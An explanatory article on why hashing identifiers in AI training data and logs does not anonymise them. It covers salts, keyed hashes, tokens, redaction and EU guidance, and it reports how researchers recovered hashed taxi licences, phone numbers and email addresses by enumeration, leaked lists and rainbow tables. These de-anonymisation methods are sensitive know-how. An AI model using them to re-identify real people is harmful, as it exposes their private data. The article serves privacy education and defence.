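# Why hashing identifiers in AI data pipelines often fails to anonymize them

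## What is a hashed identifier, and why do AI developers use one?

An identifier is a value, such as an email address, phone number or card number, that points to one person, account or device. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any input into a fixed-length string, called a hash. When a developer replaces an email address with its hash, that hash is a hashed identifier.

The customer chats, purchase tables and usage records that companies use to build AI systems often contain identifiers such as names and numbers. Hashing these identifiers takes little effort and leaves a dataset that looks free of personal details, and companies often describe the result as anonymous. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that make misleading privacy promises, have objected to that description since 2012.

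### From phone number to hash

In a July 2024 post, FTC staff hashed the fictional phone number 123-456-7890 and got 2813448ce6316cb70b38fa29c8c64130. The result is a 32-character hexadecimal number, which uses the letters a to f as extra digits. It looks random, but anyone who hashes the same phone number with the same function will always get the same result.

The length of a hash does not depend on the length of the input. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) demonstrated this with SHA-256, a widely used hash function, in a joint paper, *Introducción al hash como técnica de seudonimización de datos personales* (2019). They hashed the word "Hola" (32 bits) and a 471-page PDF of *Don Quixote* (more than 8 million bits), and both hashes were 256 bits long.

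The same paper includes a toy hash function that a reader can work through by hand. The function splits the opening of *Don Quixote* into blocks of twenty characters and replaces each letter with its place in the Spanish alphabet and each space with zero. It then multiplies each value by the character's position in the block and adds up the products. The first block, "En un lugar de la Ma", comes to 1,331, and the function keeps only the last three digits, 331. The second block comes to 1,947, which leaves 947. The function adds 331 and 947 to get 1,278, keeps 278, and continues this way through the book.

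Someone who has only the 278 cannot recover the text, because countless other texts also give 278. As AEPD and EDPS point out, this would still be a poor hash function, because it has only a thousand possible results and a forger could easily alter the text without changing the hash. Functions like SHA-256 scramble their input far more thoroughly. Changing one bit of the input should give a completely different hash, and finding two inputs with the same hash should take an impractical amount of computation.

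Developers rely on two of these properties. One is that the same input always gives the same hash. In practice, different inputs also give different hashes. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results. If a company hashes a billion different customer addresses, the chance that any two share a hash is roughly n²/2N, where n is the number of addresses and N is the number of possible hashes, or about 4 in 10⁶⁰. A hash can therefore serve as a unique label for an address.

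The other property is that nobody knows a direct way to compute the input from its hash. In *Does Hashing Make Data "Anonymous"?* (2012), Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the FTC, contrasted this with a function that adds 17 to its input, which can be reversed by subtracting 17. As far as anyone can tell, finding a corresponding step for a good hash function is not feasible. But anyone can still hash guesses and compare the results, and something as short as a phone number has few enough possible values to try them all quickly.

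### What developers want it for

Companies usually hash an identifier because, as FTC staff explain, they are uneasy about recording or sharing it but still want to match records against it later. Most uses in an AI pipeline involve this kind of matching. Counting the distinct hashes in a table gives the number of distinct users. If a hash appears twice in a list of sign-ups, one of the entries is probably a duplicate. Two departments that hash their customers' addresses in the same way can join their tables without exchanging the addresses. A security team can notice that ten thousand suspicious requests share the same hash.

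*Cryptographic Foundations of Pseudonymisation for Personal Data Protection* (2026), a survey of the field by Konstantinos Limniotis of the Greek data protection authority, gives an example from outside AI. A university wants to know how much each student uses the library. The figures are in several systems, so each student needs the same code in all of them, but whoever compiles the statistics doesn't need the student's ID. The survey also cites projects that used hashes with a secret key for smart TV viewing statistics and for system logs.

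Nobody has to read the original identifier to do any of this, but the identifier does have to produce the same hash every time. An address typed with a capital letter and the same address without it give unrelated hashes, so a developer has to settle on one spelling before hashing anything. Joining records about the same person, within or across datasets, is called linkage. The term covers both the shop analyst's useful join and the join that an outsider makes after getting hold of the same hashes.

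### Salts, keys, tokens and masks

Plain hashing has several relatives, and people use the names loosely.

A salt is a value that a developer adds to the input before hashing. The same phone number gives a different hash under a different salt, so two datasets hashed with different salts no longer match. The salt may be stored openly beside the hash, and anyone who can read it can still test guesses. In the comments under his FTC post, Felten advised keeping the salt secret. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky objected that a salt is by definition stored in the clear, and Felten conceded that he had picked the wrong word. He was describing something closer to a keyed hash.

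A keyed hash is computed with a secret key, so only someone who holds the key can test guesses about which identifier produced it. Limniotis explains that even the key holder cannot reverse the function. She can only check whether an identifier she already has matches a given hash, and she loses that ability if she destroys the key. With encryption, by contrast, anyone who holds the decryption key can recover the original value.

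A token is a random replacement for an identifier, with no mathematical relation to it. A developer who may need the original again keeps a lookup table that pairs each identifier with its token. In its *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, treats the table itself as personal data, so the developer has to protect it.

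Partial masking hides some characters of an identifier and leaves the rest visible, as on a receipt that shows only the last four digits of a card number.

### One support chat, from website to vendor

Take an invented customer, Nora Vale, a vet who orders a vaccine fridge from an online shop. The fridge arrives dented and she opens the support chat. The shop intends to train a chatbot on its old support chats, and an engineer prepares them. Nora's record might look like this before and after:

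| Part of the record | As the shop collects it | After cleaning | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | nora.vale@mail.example | a 32-character hash | hashing |
| Phone number | 123-456-7890 | 2813448ce6316cb70b38fa29c8c64130 | hashing |
| Card number | sixteen digits, the last four 0042 | twelve hidden digits, then 0042 | partial masking |
| Customer number | 88213 | QX7PLM | replacement with a token |
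| Street address | 3 Harbour Row | nothing | deletion |
| Message | "The fridge is dented. I'm the only vet on the island, so please ring 123-456-7890 today." | the same words, with PHONE in place of the number | redaction |

Redaction means detecting identifiers in running text and removing or replacing them. It differs from hashing a column because the software first has to find an identifier, such as a phone number, among the other words.

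The shop needs most of the real values when it collects them, because someone has to call Nora back, but some identifiers never need to reach the shop. Limniotis describes a mobile app that runs a phone's unique device ID through a one-way function before sending any usage data, so the company behind the app never holds the original ID.

The treatments in the table fit naturally into the cleaning step. Suppose Nora wrote twice about the same fridge, once by chat and once through a web form. The engineer can tell from the matching email hashes that both messages came from one customer. If the orders table has email hashes from the same function, he can also look up whether the shop replaced the fridge, and so judge whether the support agent's answer is worth imitating.

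The email hash has little value as training text, because a model learns nothing about customer support from 32 random-looking characters. The developer may delete the column or keep it separately for bookkeeping, for instance to avoid splitting Nora's chats between the training and test data, or to find them if she asks the shop to erase them.

After the chatbot goes live, Nora returns to ask about the replacement. The shop's software needs her real customer number to find the order. If the language model runs on another company's servers, the shop can send that company a hash of her email address with each request instead of the address itself. Then, if one account sends many abusive messages, the other company can see that they come from the same account and ask the shop to deal with it.

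Each exchange also adds an entry to an LLM log, a stored record of prompts, outputs and metadata from the use of a large language model. Hashing the user field changes only one piece of metadata and does not change the conversation. If Nora typed her phone number into the chat, the number is in the log unless redaction software removed it.

Finally, the shop may pass part of the log to an outside vendor, perhaps to rate the chatbot's answers or to investigate a break-in. The EDPB gives an example in which a company prepares its security logs for an external response team. The company replaces IP addresses and login credentials with the output of a keyed one-way function if they are hard enough to guess, and removes them otherwise. The response team can still see which log entries belong together. More generally, the EDPB advises leaving the replacement identifiers out of a transfer unless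 the recipient has to match records that arrive at different times or send results back.

### Unreadable, unrecoverable, unidentifiable

Suppose the shop now announces that its cleaned chats are anonymous. It could mean any of three things.

It could mean that nobody can read Nora's phone number off the page, which is true of any hash. Felten demonstrated this in an FTC post. He printed what he presented as the hash of his Social Security number, then admitted at the end that he had hashed the words "my SSN" instead, which no reader could have known by looking at it.

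The shop could also mean that nobody can recover the number. Whether that is true depends on how many inputs are possible and whether the calculation used a secret, not on how the hash looks. Nora's hash was made without a secret, and anyone who remembers the example in the FTC's 2024 post already knows the phone number behind the hash in her cleaned record.

The shop could also mean that nobody can work out which person the record describes. Customers are likely to understand the claim this way, but a better hash would not make it true, because the message still mentions the only vet on the island. Anyone who knows which island the shop delivered to can find her. Finding out which person a supposedly anonymous record describes is called re-identification, and replacing the phone hash with a random token would not prevent it here. Limniotis gives the standard medical example, in which a hospital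 replaces social security numbers and removes names, but the date of birth, gender and postal code left in the table may be enough to identify a patient.

Under European law, anonymous data is data that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. All other data is personal data, and EU member states want to keep that definition unchanged in the current round of reform, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). Pseudonymised data can be tied to a person only with additional information, such as a key or a lookup table, which the company stores separately and protects. It generally remains personal data for the company that holds the key.

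A person can be identified without being named. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a consultation draft from July 2026, says that to identify a person means to distinguish them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. The board's example is an advertising company that receives no names, email addresses or IP addresses from the websites it serves, only a code derived from the characteristics of each visitor's device. The company uses the code to follow visitors from site to site and choose their adverts, and in the board's view it has identified them. The draft's list of plainly non-anonymous data includes replacement identifiers that someone can easily reverse engineer and those that can themselves single a person out. While people remain identifiable in either way, the EDPB wants companies to stop describing the data as "anonymous" or "de-identified".

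## How can a one-way function be undone by guessing?

Nobody knows how to run a good hash function backwards, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result matches the stored hash. This guessing attack works against any hash function the attacker can run, however well designed, if she can guess the right input in a reasonable time.

In his 2012 FTC post, Felten illustrated this with Social Security numbers, the nine-digit numbers the US government uses to identify people. He imagined an analyst who hashes every possible number and compares each result with the target hash. One of them has to match, and because there are only a billion possibilities, Felten estimated that a laptop could hash them all in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee.

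Trying every possible input like this is an enumeration attack. A dictionary attack instead tries a list of likely inputs, such as the surnames in a phone book, and can miss someone with an unusual name. The distinction hardly matters when there are very few possible inputs. Reardon, Egelman and colleagues (2026) mention in *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies* that Facebook hashes the "m" or "f" that stands for a user's gender and presents this as a privacy measure, but two guesses are enough to undo the hash.

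### How long the search takes

The time for a full search depends on two numbers:

time = number of candidates ÷ hashes per second

Marx, Zimmer and colleagues (2018), in *Hashing of personally identifiable information is not sufficient*, tested the kind of hashed identifiers that web tracking services keep. They could compute 844 million SHA-256 hashes per second, according to Ali and Dyo (2020), in *Practical Hash-Based Anonymity for MAC Addresses*. For Social Security numbers, that gives:

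1,000,000,000 ÷ 844,000,000 ≈ 1.2 seconds

On average the right number would turn up about halfway through. Felten's estimate of a coffee break was fair for a laptop of the time. In *Analysing the privacy policies of Wi-Fi trackers*, Demir, Cunche and Lauradoux (2014) measured 11 million hashes per second without a separate graphics card, using SHA-1, the function Felten used. At that rate a billion guesses take a minute and a half. By 2024 FTC staff were writing that the job takes seconds.

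The formula gives a minimum time because it counts only the hashing. Marx and colleagues also recovered a million hashed MAC addresses, the numbers that identify phones and laptops on Wi-Fi and Bluetooth networks. For the roughly 410 billion candidates, the formula gives eight minutes, but the search took 13 minutes and 22 seconds, presumably because the computer also had to check each result against the stored hashes.

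One search was enough for all one million addresses, because the guesser hashes each candidate once and looks for the result anywhere in the file. The search took less than a thousandth of a second per address. People in a large dataset are therefore hardly safer from this attack than people in a small one.

The number of hashes a computer can calculate per second also keeps rising. Reardon and colleagues note that the graphics cards widely used to train AI can test many guesses at once. A company that hashes one customer's address at a time gains nothing from this, so better hardware mostly helps the guesser. *10 Misunderstandings Related to Anonymisation*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), includes the belief that anonymisation lasts forever. That belief is wrong partly because cloud computing has made so much computing power affordable. Anyone who publishes hashes today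 also has to consider the computers that guessers will have in ten years.

### How many inputs would be enough?

The UK's Office for National Statistics faced this question when it designed a way to link people's records. It said in one report that it had anonymised names, dates of birth and addresses with a hash function, which it called "a one-way process that is irreversible" without significant effort and tools that its research environment did not provide.

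Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) argue in *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* that a hash function is close to one-way only if there are too many possible inputs to try and all of them are equally likely. Names, dates of birth and addresses don't meet that standard. They also note that common statistical software such as R can compute hashes, so guessing doesn't require special tools.

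They set the minimum at 112 bits of entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain a guesser is about a value. A fair coin toss has one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities, so ten bits means 1,024 possibilities and 112 bits means about 5 × 10³³. Entropy is lower if some values are more likely than others. Tossing a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has less than half a bit, because anyone who always guesses heads will usually be right.

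Common identifiers fall a long way short of 112 bits, even if every value is equally likely:

| Input | Possible values | Bits | Full search at 844 million hashes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security number | 1 billion | about 30 | 1.2 seconds |
| IPv4 address (the older, shorter kind of internet address) | 4.3 billion | 32 | 5 seconds |
| Device address, counting only prefixes in use | 410 billion | about 39 | 8 minutes |
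| Device address, counting every 48-bit number | 281 trillion | 48 | 4 days |
| Minimum set by Culnane and colleagues | 5 × 10³³ | 112 | 2 × 10¹⁷ years |

The 112-bit threshold is arguably stricter than necessary, because a full search at 70 bits would already take the same equipment about 44,000 years. But the identifiers in the table would fail a much more lenient test too.

### Structure and uneven use

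An identifier can have far fewer possible values than its length suggests. AEPD and EDPS give the example of a Spanish mobile number, written as a plus sign and eleven digits. At eight bits per character, the number takes up 96 bits. Since all but one of the characters must be digits, they reduce this to about 41 bits. Every Spanish number starts with +34, which leaves nine unknown digits, or 30 bits. Mobile numbers start with 6 or 7, which leaves 200 million possibilities, or 28 bits.

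Spain has fewer than 60 million mobile lines (26 bits), and its largest operator has fewer than 20 million. The paper gives 20 bits for the operator's lines, but the right figure is about 24, since 20 bits covers only about a million numbers. Narrowing the search to either group requires a list of the numbers in use. The authorities estimate that an ordinary desktop computer could hash every number on such a list for one operator in under 20 seconds.

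Having few real identifiers lets a hash serve as a unique label, but also makes the identifier behind the hash easy to guess.

Hashed device addresses are easier to guess because most possible addresses are unused. Demir and colleagues studied companies that track shoppers by recording the addresses their phones broadcast while looking for Wi-Fi. (Many phones now broadcast random addresses instead.) Several of the companies relied on hashing to make the addresses anonymous. The first half of a device address is a prefix assigned to a manufacturer, and at the time only about 0.1% of the possible prefixes had been assigned. That alone cut the search from 2⁴⁸ candidates to about 2³⁸.

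The researchers then carried a laptop through public places and collected more than 15,000 addresses from passing devices. These addresses had only 859 different prefixes, and 87 of those prefixes accounted for half the addresses. A guesser who starts with the most common prefixes will therefore find most addresses early. The 709 prefixes that covered 99% of the sample contain about 12 billion possible addresses. The researchers searched them all in 11 seconds using SHA-1 on an ordinary graphics card, while the formula predicts just under 10 seconds.

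Other data in the same record can narrow the search further. Some of the tracking companies stored the name of the phone's manufacturer beside the hash, so a guesser could skip every other manufacturer's prefixes. Felten had warned in 2012 that the analyst might know other things about the person.

A very common value can be identified from how often its hash appears, even when nobody can test guesses. The ONS had used a keyed hash, and Culnane and colleagues accept that a well-chosen secret key stops a dictionary attack. But the same surname still produces the same keyed hash every time, and Smith is so common in Britain that the most frequent hash in the surname column would almost certainly stand for Smith.

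The ONS method also included a table of scores for how similar two names are in spelling, so that records with typing errors could still be matched. The names in the table were hashed, but the scores were not, and anyone with a list of surnames can work out the same scores. Culnane and colleagues did so for about 351,000 Australian surnames and found that more than 56% had a set of scores that no other name shared, which would be enough to identify them without the key. Someone who had identified only Smith could identify 196 of the 206 names that resembled it, then use those to find more.

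The researchers had no access to the ONS data and did not claim that anyone had stolen it. The records were in a secure environment with other protections. The researchers praised the office for publishing its method and responding constructively, but they were concerned that others might use the method in less controlled settings because the ONS had described it as able to resist all currently feasible attacks.

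### Doing the work in advance

A guesser doesn't have to repeat the search for each new file. Felten's analyst could hash all billion Social Security numbers once, store each number beside its hash, and then look up any hash almost instantly. At nine bytes per number and 20 per SHA-1 hash, the table would take up 29 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Larger sets of identifiers need more storage. Web Policy's *Questionable Crypto in Retail Analytics* (2014) estimates that a full table of device addresses would take up about 8.5 terabytes. Many people would need several days to download that much, but it would fit on a single large hard drive today. For still larger sets, storage can become the main obstacle.

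In 1980 the cryptographer Martin Hellman proposed a compromise between computing every hash afresh for each search and storing them all. Philippe Oechslin later improved it into what is now called a rainbow table. Reardon and colleagues describe the idea as a walk. It starts with one candidate, a fixed rule turns that candidate's hash into the next candidate, and the process repeats. The table holds only the start and end of each walk. To look up a hash, the computer continues the walk from that hash until it reaches an end that is in the table, then repeats the walk from the corresponding start until it finds the input that produced the hash.

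If each walk passes through a thousand candidates, the table needs roughly a thousandth of the space of a full table. In practice it needs more, because walks can merge and cover the same candidates twice. Each lookup takes longer than in a full table, but far less time than a new search.

Both kinds of table work only if whoever builds them knows in advance exactly what goes into the hash function. Adding a salt therefore stops them from working, but it doesn't by itself prevent a new search.

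### Why a newer function or a longer hash doesn't help

Replacing MD5 hashes of phone numbers with SHA-256 hashes doesn't prevent someone from recovering the numbers by guessing. MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, has a bad reputation because researchers can construct two different inputs with the same hash, which a forger could use to swap one document for another. SHA-256 has no known flaw of this kind, but guessing doesn't depend on that flaw. It only requires that the same input always produce the same hash, which is true of both functions.

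A newer function may take longer to compute, which slows guessing a little. Marx and colleagues needed about four minutes to recover their million device addresses from MD5 hashes, and a little over 13 from SHA-256. Demir and colleagues searched their 709 prefixes in seven seconds with MD5 and 160 seconds with SHA-512. Making a search take 23 times as long is equivalent to adding about four and a half bits of entropy, but by the table above, a device address is more than 70 bits short. Functions designed for storing passwords are deliberately slow and delay the guesser much more, but the number of candidates stays the same.

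The length of the hash doesn't matter much either. SHA-512 hashes are four times as long as MD5 hashes, but a guesser still has only a billion Social Security numbers to try. The extra time in Demir's test came from the heavier calculation.

A much shorter hash would leave the guesser with more doubt. If a function had only 65,536 possible results, about 15,000 Social Security numbers would share each one, so a match would no longer identify a single number. The people who could have produced the same hash form an anonymity set. According to the tutorial *The Pitfalls of Hashing for Privacy*, such a set is the best privacy that hash functions can achieve, and hashing is "only rarely effective" in practice. Developers also chose hashing to tell customers apart, and a shorter hash makes that harder because different customers can share the same one.

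### The New York taxi release

In March 2014 New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission tweeted a chart of the city's taxi traffic. Chris Whong, an open data advocate, asked whether the data behind it was available. Gotham Gazette's *TLC's Unintended Taxicab Confession* recounts that he then obtained the files through a freedom of information request. They covered more than 173 million trips from 2013. In June he published them online.

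Each record showed when and where a trip started and ended. It also included MD5 hashes in place of the taxi's medallion number, which is painted on the car, and the driver's licence number. The commission used hashes so researchers could follow one taxi through the year without, it assumed, knowing which taxi it was.

Then someone on Reddit noticed a driver who seemed to be doing an impossible amount of business. Vijay Pandurangan, a software developer, recognised the driver's code as the MD5 hash of the single character 0. The busy driver was probably an error in the data, but Pandurangan could tell from the code that the commission had hashed the numbers without adding anything secret.

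There weren't many numbers to try. A licence number had six digits, or seven if it started with 5, and Pandurangan counted about 3 million possibilities. Medallion numbers followed three patterns, such as 5X55 or XXX555, which allowed about 19 million more. That makes 22 million candidates, or a little over 24 bits, about the same as the numbers of Spain's largest mobile operator. (Published counts differ. Gotham Gazette has 24 million in total, while Reardon and colleagues give 19,000 for the medallions, which looks like a slip for 19 million.)

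Pandurangan hashed all 22 million candidates in less than two minutes. Replacing the hashes throughout the dataset took longer, but with about ten rented computers he finished within an hour. Gawker's *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip* called MD5 a "notoriously weak cryptographic algorithm". That may have misled readers, because Pandurangan had not used any weakness in MD5, and trying 22 million candidates would have worked against SHA-256 too.

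Other public records linked the recovered licence numbers to drivers' names, so anyone willing to spend two hours could find out who had driven each trip. Pandurangan warned that it would be easy to calculate a driver's gross income or infer where he lived.

Passengers were exposed too, although the data contained no passenger names or numbers. Reardon and colleagues describe how journalists took photographs of celebrities getting into taxis, read the medallion number off the car and hashed it. They could then find the trip in the data, including the passenger's destination and tip. They didn't need a list of 22 million candidates, because the photograph showed the right number.

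A spokesman told Gotham Gazette that the commission would review how the anonymisation had failed and make any improvements it thought necessary. By then the files had been public for a week, and the commission could not get the copies back.

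## How many hashed phone numbers and email addresses have researchers recovered?

New York's taxi numbers had only 22 million possible values. Phone numbers and email addresses, which appear in almost any customer file, have far more. Researchers can still recover practically every hashed mobile number, and in a 2026 test they recovered 97% of six million hashed email addresses.

### From 52 trillion phone numbers to 118 billion

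Messaging apps usually check which people in a new user's address book already use the app, and some upload hashes of the phone numbers instead of the numbers themselves. In *All the Numbers are US* (2021), Hagen, Weinert and colleagues measured how hard it would be to turn those hashes back into numbers. The attacker could be the company that runs the app, one of its employees, an intruder, or a government agency that demands the data.

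An international phone number has up to 15 digits. That would allow a quadrillion combinations, but most of them can't be real phone numbers. Every number starts with a country code, followed by a prefix that usually belongs to a particular phone company, and then a subscriber number whose length depends on the prefix.

The researchers used these rules to shorten the list of candidates. The numbering plans on file with the International Telecommunication Union allow about 52 trillion numbers, of which 758 billion are mobile numbers. Google's published software for validating phone numbers accepts 353 billion of those. The researchers then tried to register one number of each remaining kind with WhatsApp, which rejected some as too long or too short. That left 118 billion candidates, or about 37 bits.

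For most countries, the search is much smaller. *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* (2022), a longer journal version, gives separate counts of possible phone numbers for ten countries. Austria accounts for 94 billion of the 118 billion, more than 10,000 for each resident, leaving about 24 billion for the rest of the world. The United States has 506 million, so a guesser who knows that a file contains American customers can ignore more than 99% of the worldwide list.

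### A table, a smaller table and a full search

Hagen and colleagues compared three ways of recovering the numbers, using SHA-1, the function that the messenger Signal used at the time.

The fastest method was a lookup table that pairs each phone number with its hash. The researchers kept it in the memory of a large server, which answered 10,000 queries in one second, or 0.1 milliseconds per hash. They measured this speed on a partial table, because only 8 billion numbers, 6.8% of the total, fitted in memory. A complete table would need several terabytes of memory, which the researchers thought a large company or a government could afford. It would also fit on an ordinary 4-terabyte disk, but lookups would take longer.

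A rainbow table saves a lot of space by storing only the start and end of each long chain of candidates. Standard rainbow tables work poorly for phone numbers because most of their chains pass through numbers that cannot exist. The researchers estimated that a standard table for all numbers of 7 to 15 digits would take up 230 terabytes and take 26 years to build on their desktop computer. They therefore changed the rule that picks the next candidate, so that each hash leads to a position on the list of 118 billion valid numbers.

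Researchers built a 24-gigabyte table in about a day of computing and used it to recover more than 99.99% of the hashed phone numbers, at an average of 52 milliseconds each. The first fifteenth of the table, ready after 98 minutes, was enough to recover over half. A file that size is easy to copy, so only one person has to build it.

The third method, an enumeration attack that used no table, took 15.3 hours to find 10,000 numbers. Finding a million took only slightly longer, an average of 57 milliseconds per number.

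| Method | Preparation | Storage | Time for 10,000 hashes | Best average per hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table in memory (2021) | 13 hours for the partial table | at least 3.3 TB for all numbers | 1 second | 0.1 ms |
| Rainbow table (2021) | 24.5 hours | 24 GB | 520 seconds | 52 ms |
| Full search (2021) | none | none | 15.3 hours | 57 ms |
| Full search (2022) | none | none | 37 seconds | 0.065 ms |

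### Why a 13-second search took 15 hours

The two graphics cards in the 2021 test could in theory compute 9.5 billion SHA-1 hashes per second. At that speed, hashing 118 billion candidates would take less than 13 seconds, but the measured time was more than 4,000 times as long.

Most of the delay came from setting up jobs, which took far longer than the hashing. The researchers used a popular password-guessing program that runs fastest when it can spread one long series of candidates across the whole graphics card, but phone numbers come in many short series. Nearly 159,000 prefixes, for instance, have four-digit subscriber numbers, so each has only 10,000 candidates. The program handled every prefix as a separate job. Even on the longer series, it reached only about 1% of its theoretical speed.

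For the journal version, Hagen and colleagues read the program's source code and found that it could also process many prefixes at once. They repeated the test on a single consumer graphics card, nominally slower than the earlier pair. The old approach took 20 hours on this card, while processing the prefixes together took about an hour. Another free program that also processes prefixes together took 37 seconds.

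Searching for a million hashes took 65 seconds because the computer had more comparisons to make. SHA-256 took a little over two minutes for 10,000 hashes and about five minutes for a million. The researchers' figure of under 150 seconds for the world's mobile numbers therefore holds for SHA-256 only in the smaller batches.

For a large file, a fresh search had become faster per hash than looking the numbers up in a table. The 15-hour figure from 2021 was no longer reassuring a year later, even without any improvement in hardware. The theoretical minimum was a better guide to how long the hashes would resist recovery.

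The researchers left out landlines, but those are no harder to recover. The NZ Herald reported that news coverage of the New Zealand tax office's use of hashing prompted a software developer to write a program that recovers any hashed landline number in the country in 0.15 seconds. Reardon and colleagues hashed all ten billion possible North American numbers with SHA-256, including invalid ones, and the lookup table was about 420 gigabytes.

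Signal removed hash-based contact matching from its Android app in September 2020. Hagen and colleagues checked the privacy policies of eleven messengers in 2022 and found that most of the services still relied on hashing.

### Guessing email addresses from lists

Nobody can try every possible email address. Even at a single provider, there are 36¹⁵, or about 2 × 10²³, possible addresses with exactly fifteen letters and digits before the @ sign. A machine that computes 450 billion hashes per second would need about 16,000 years to try them all.

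Far fewer email addresses exist than are possible. *Four cents to deanonymize* (Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan, 2018) cited an estimate of about 5 billion and calculated that one rented computer could hash them all in about ten milliseconds, for less than a hundredth of a cent. The calculation assumes that the attacker already has the addresses. Success therefore depends mostly on how many real addresses the attacker can collect or guess, and hardly at all on computing power.

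According to Acar and colleagues, earlier studies had recovered between 42% and 70% of hashed email addresses with simple rules and limited resources. They refer readers to *The Pitfalls of Hashing for Privacy*, which uses email addresses as one of its three case studies. Email addresses were already easy to collect in 2018. Leaks from hacked websites had put hundreds of millions into circulation, marketers sold lists with millions more, some sorted by religion or illness, and software could gather others from web pages. A guesser could also generate likely addresses from common names and patterns such as name.surname.

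Companies were selling the recovery of hashed email addresses as a service. Datafinder, a marketing company, charged four cents to recover an email address from its hash and promised to succeed with 70% of them. For a small extra fee, it added the person's name, postal address and phone number. Another company, Infutor, said it had recovered nearly three million email addresses in one job. These are the sellers' own figures, and the Princeton researchers did not test them. The researchers argued that the four-cent price contradicted claims by companies sharing hashes that the addresses were impossible to recover.

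In Princeton CITP's *I never signed up for this! Privacy implications of email tracking* (2017), Englehardt expected that password-guessing methods, which had become very good at trying plausible strings first, would also work on email addresses. If so, a trillion guesses, costing six cents, would be enough to produce most of the addresses in use.

Hashed email addresses ought to be easier to recover than hashed passwords, because most people want an address that others can remember, while websites press them to choose passwords that are hard to guess. Englehardt and his co-authors studied how marketing emails pass the recipient's address to tracking companies, usually as a hash. In a third of the hashed cases, the company also received the part after the @ sign in plain text, which left less to guess.

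The prices in both posts are out of date. In 2017, a rented machine computed 73 billion MD5 hashes per second for $14.40 an hour. By March 2018, another computed 450 billion per second for $24.48 an hour, so the cost of a trillion guesses had dropped from about six cents, already too little to deter anyone, to one and a half.

### Gravatar

Gravatar is a service that lets people show the same profile picture on many websites. When someone posts a comment, the site hashes their email address and uses the hash to fetch their picture. The hash is part of the picture's web address, so any visitor can read it. Many people have a Gravatar account without knowing it. Reardon and colleagues point out that everyone who opens an account with WordPress, which belongs to the same group, gets one automatically.

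In October 2020 a security researcher published a way of collecting Gravatar profiles in bulk. Others then used it to copy 167 million names, usernames and MD5 hashes of email addresses. They recovered 114 million of the addresses (68%) and circulated them with the names, according to *Gravatar Data Breach*, a notice from the leak-checking service Have I Been Pwned.

WP Tavern's *Gravatar Says It Was Not Hacked* (2021) reported that 72% of the recovered addresses were already in Have I Been Pwned's database from other leaks, so old leaks could account for most of the recoveries. The other 32 million or so were not in the database, so whoever recovered them must have had other lists or guessed well. There is no reason to think the 53 million unrecovered addresses would have withstood a longer attempt.

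Gravatar replied that nobody had hacked it. The names and hashes were public by design, but the email addresses were meant to stay private.

It happened again on a smaller scale in October 2024, when someone worked out 421,000 players' email addresses from the Gravatar links in an online game. Have I Been Pwned's *Earth 2 Data Breach* records that the game's operator then switched the feature off. A month earlier, the developers of Apache Answer, a question-and-answer program, had warned that their Gravatar links leaked addresses in the same way and recommended replacing MD5 with SHA-256. Walton's *CVE-2024-40761* (2024) quotes a reply calling this "almost no change" for practical purposes. The reply was correct, since a newer hash function doesn't stop anyone from guessing addresses.

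### Six million hashes from data brokers

Reardon and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far on hashes from data brokers, which collect and sell personal data. Four brokers gave them free samples containing 6.04 million hashed email addresses. Each hash came with an advertising ID, a random number that apps use to recognise a phone. The brokers described the data as anonymous.

The researchers first tried a dictionary attack with email addresses from old leaks. In an hour or two of searching the internet, they found 1.65 billion addresses from six leaks, which matched 42% of the hashes. They then asked Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, to check the hashes against his collection of 5.7 billion addresses, and he matched 88%.

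The summary of their article applies the 88% to all the hashes they obtained, but Hunt checked only 1.1 million. He stores SHA-1 hashes, so he did not check the largest sample, which had 4.9 million rows and used MD5. The researchers saw no reason to expect a different result for that sample. It might have been somewhat lower, because the sample had the lowest match rate in the first test, at 41%.

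They also estimated that 6.5 billion addresses would cover nearly everyone, assuming that the match rate would rise in proportion to the length of the list. It seems to have risen more slowly than that in their own data. In the three samples that Hunt checked, the shorter list had matched 48%, and his list, which was more than three times as long, matched less than twice as many. The last 12% probably includes many people whose addresses rarely appear in leaks, so a longer list of the same kind may not find them quickly.

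The lists are still growing. Hunt's *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All* describes a single collection with 1.96 billion different addresses, more than all six leaks in the first test. Some brokers sell the finished lookup table. Reardon and colleagues found an offer, still online in April 2026, of 650 million addresses with the owners' names, birthdates and phone numbers. It also included the MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 hashes of each address, so a buyer wouldn't have to compute them.

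Guessing addresses recovered more of the six million hashes than checking them against any list. Researchers who had recently published a study on passwords offered to run their own tools on the hashes and recovered over 97% within days. This was close to what Englehardt had predicted nine years earlier, although Reardon and colleagues don't report how many guesses it took or what it cost. The recovered addresses also worked. Reardon's team sent survey invitations to a random selection of them, and 369 people completed the survey.

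In a last test, the researchers combined common names, words and numbers with the domains of popular email providers, without using leaked addresses. They stored the results in rainbow tables and tried them on a thousand hashes from each of three samples. The tables recovered more than half of the hashed addresses. The most productive table, which contained addresses built from a single name or word and a number, recovered 23.5% by itself. A table of addresses built from a first name, a letter and a last name recovered 12%. However, the researchers had partly learned from leaks which patterns to try, so someone with no leaked data might have needed longer to do as well.

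| Hashed email addresses | Number tested | What the guessers used | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravatar profiles | 167 million | unknown | 68% |
| Broker samples | 6.04 million | 1.65 billion leaked addresses | 42% |
| Three of the broker samples | 1.1 million | Hunt's 5.7 billion leaked addresses | 88% |
| Three of the broker samples | 1,000 from each | invented addresses | over 50% |
| Broker samples | 6.04 million | password-guessing tools | over 97% |

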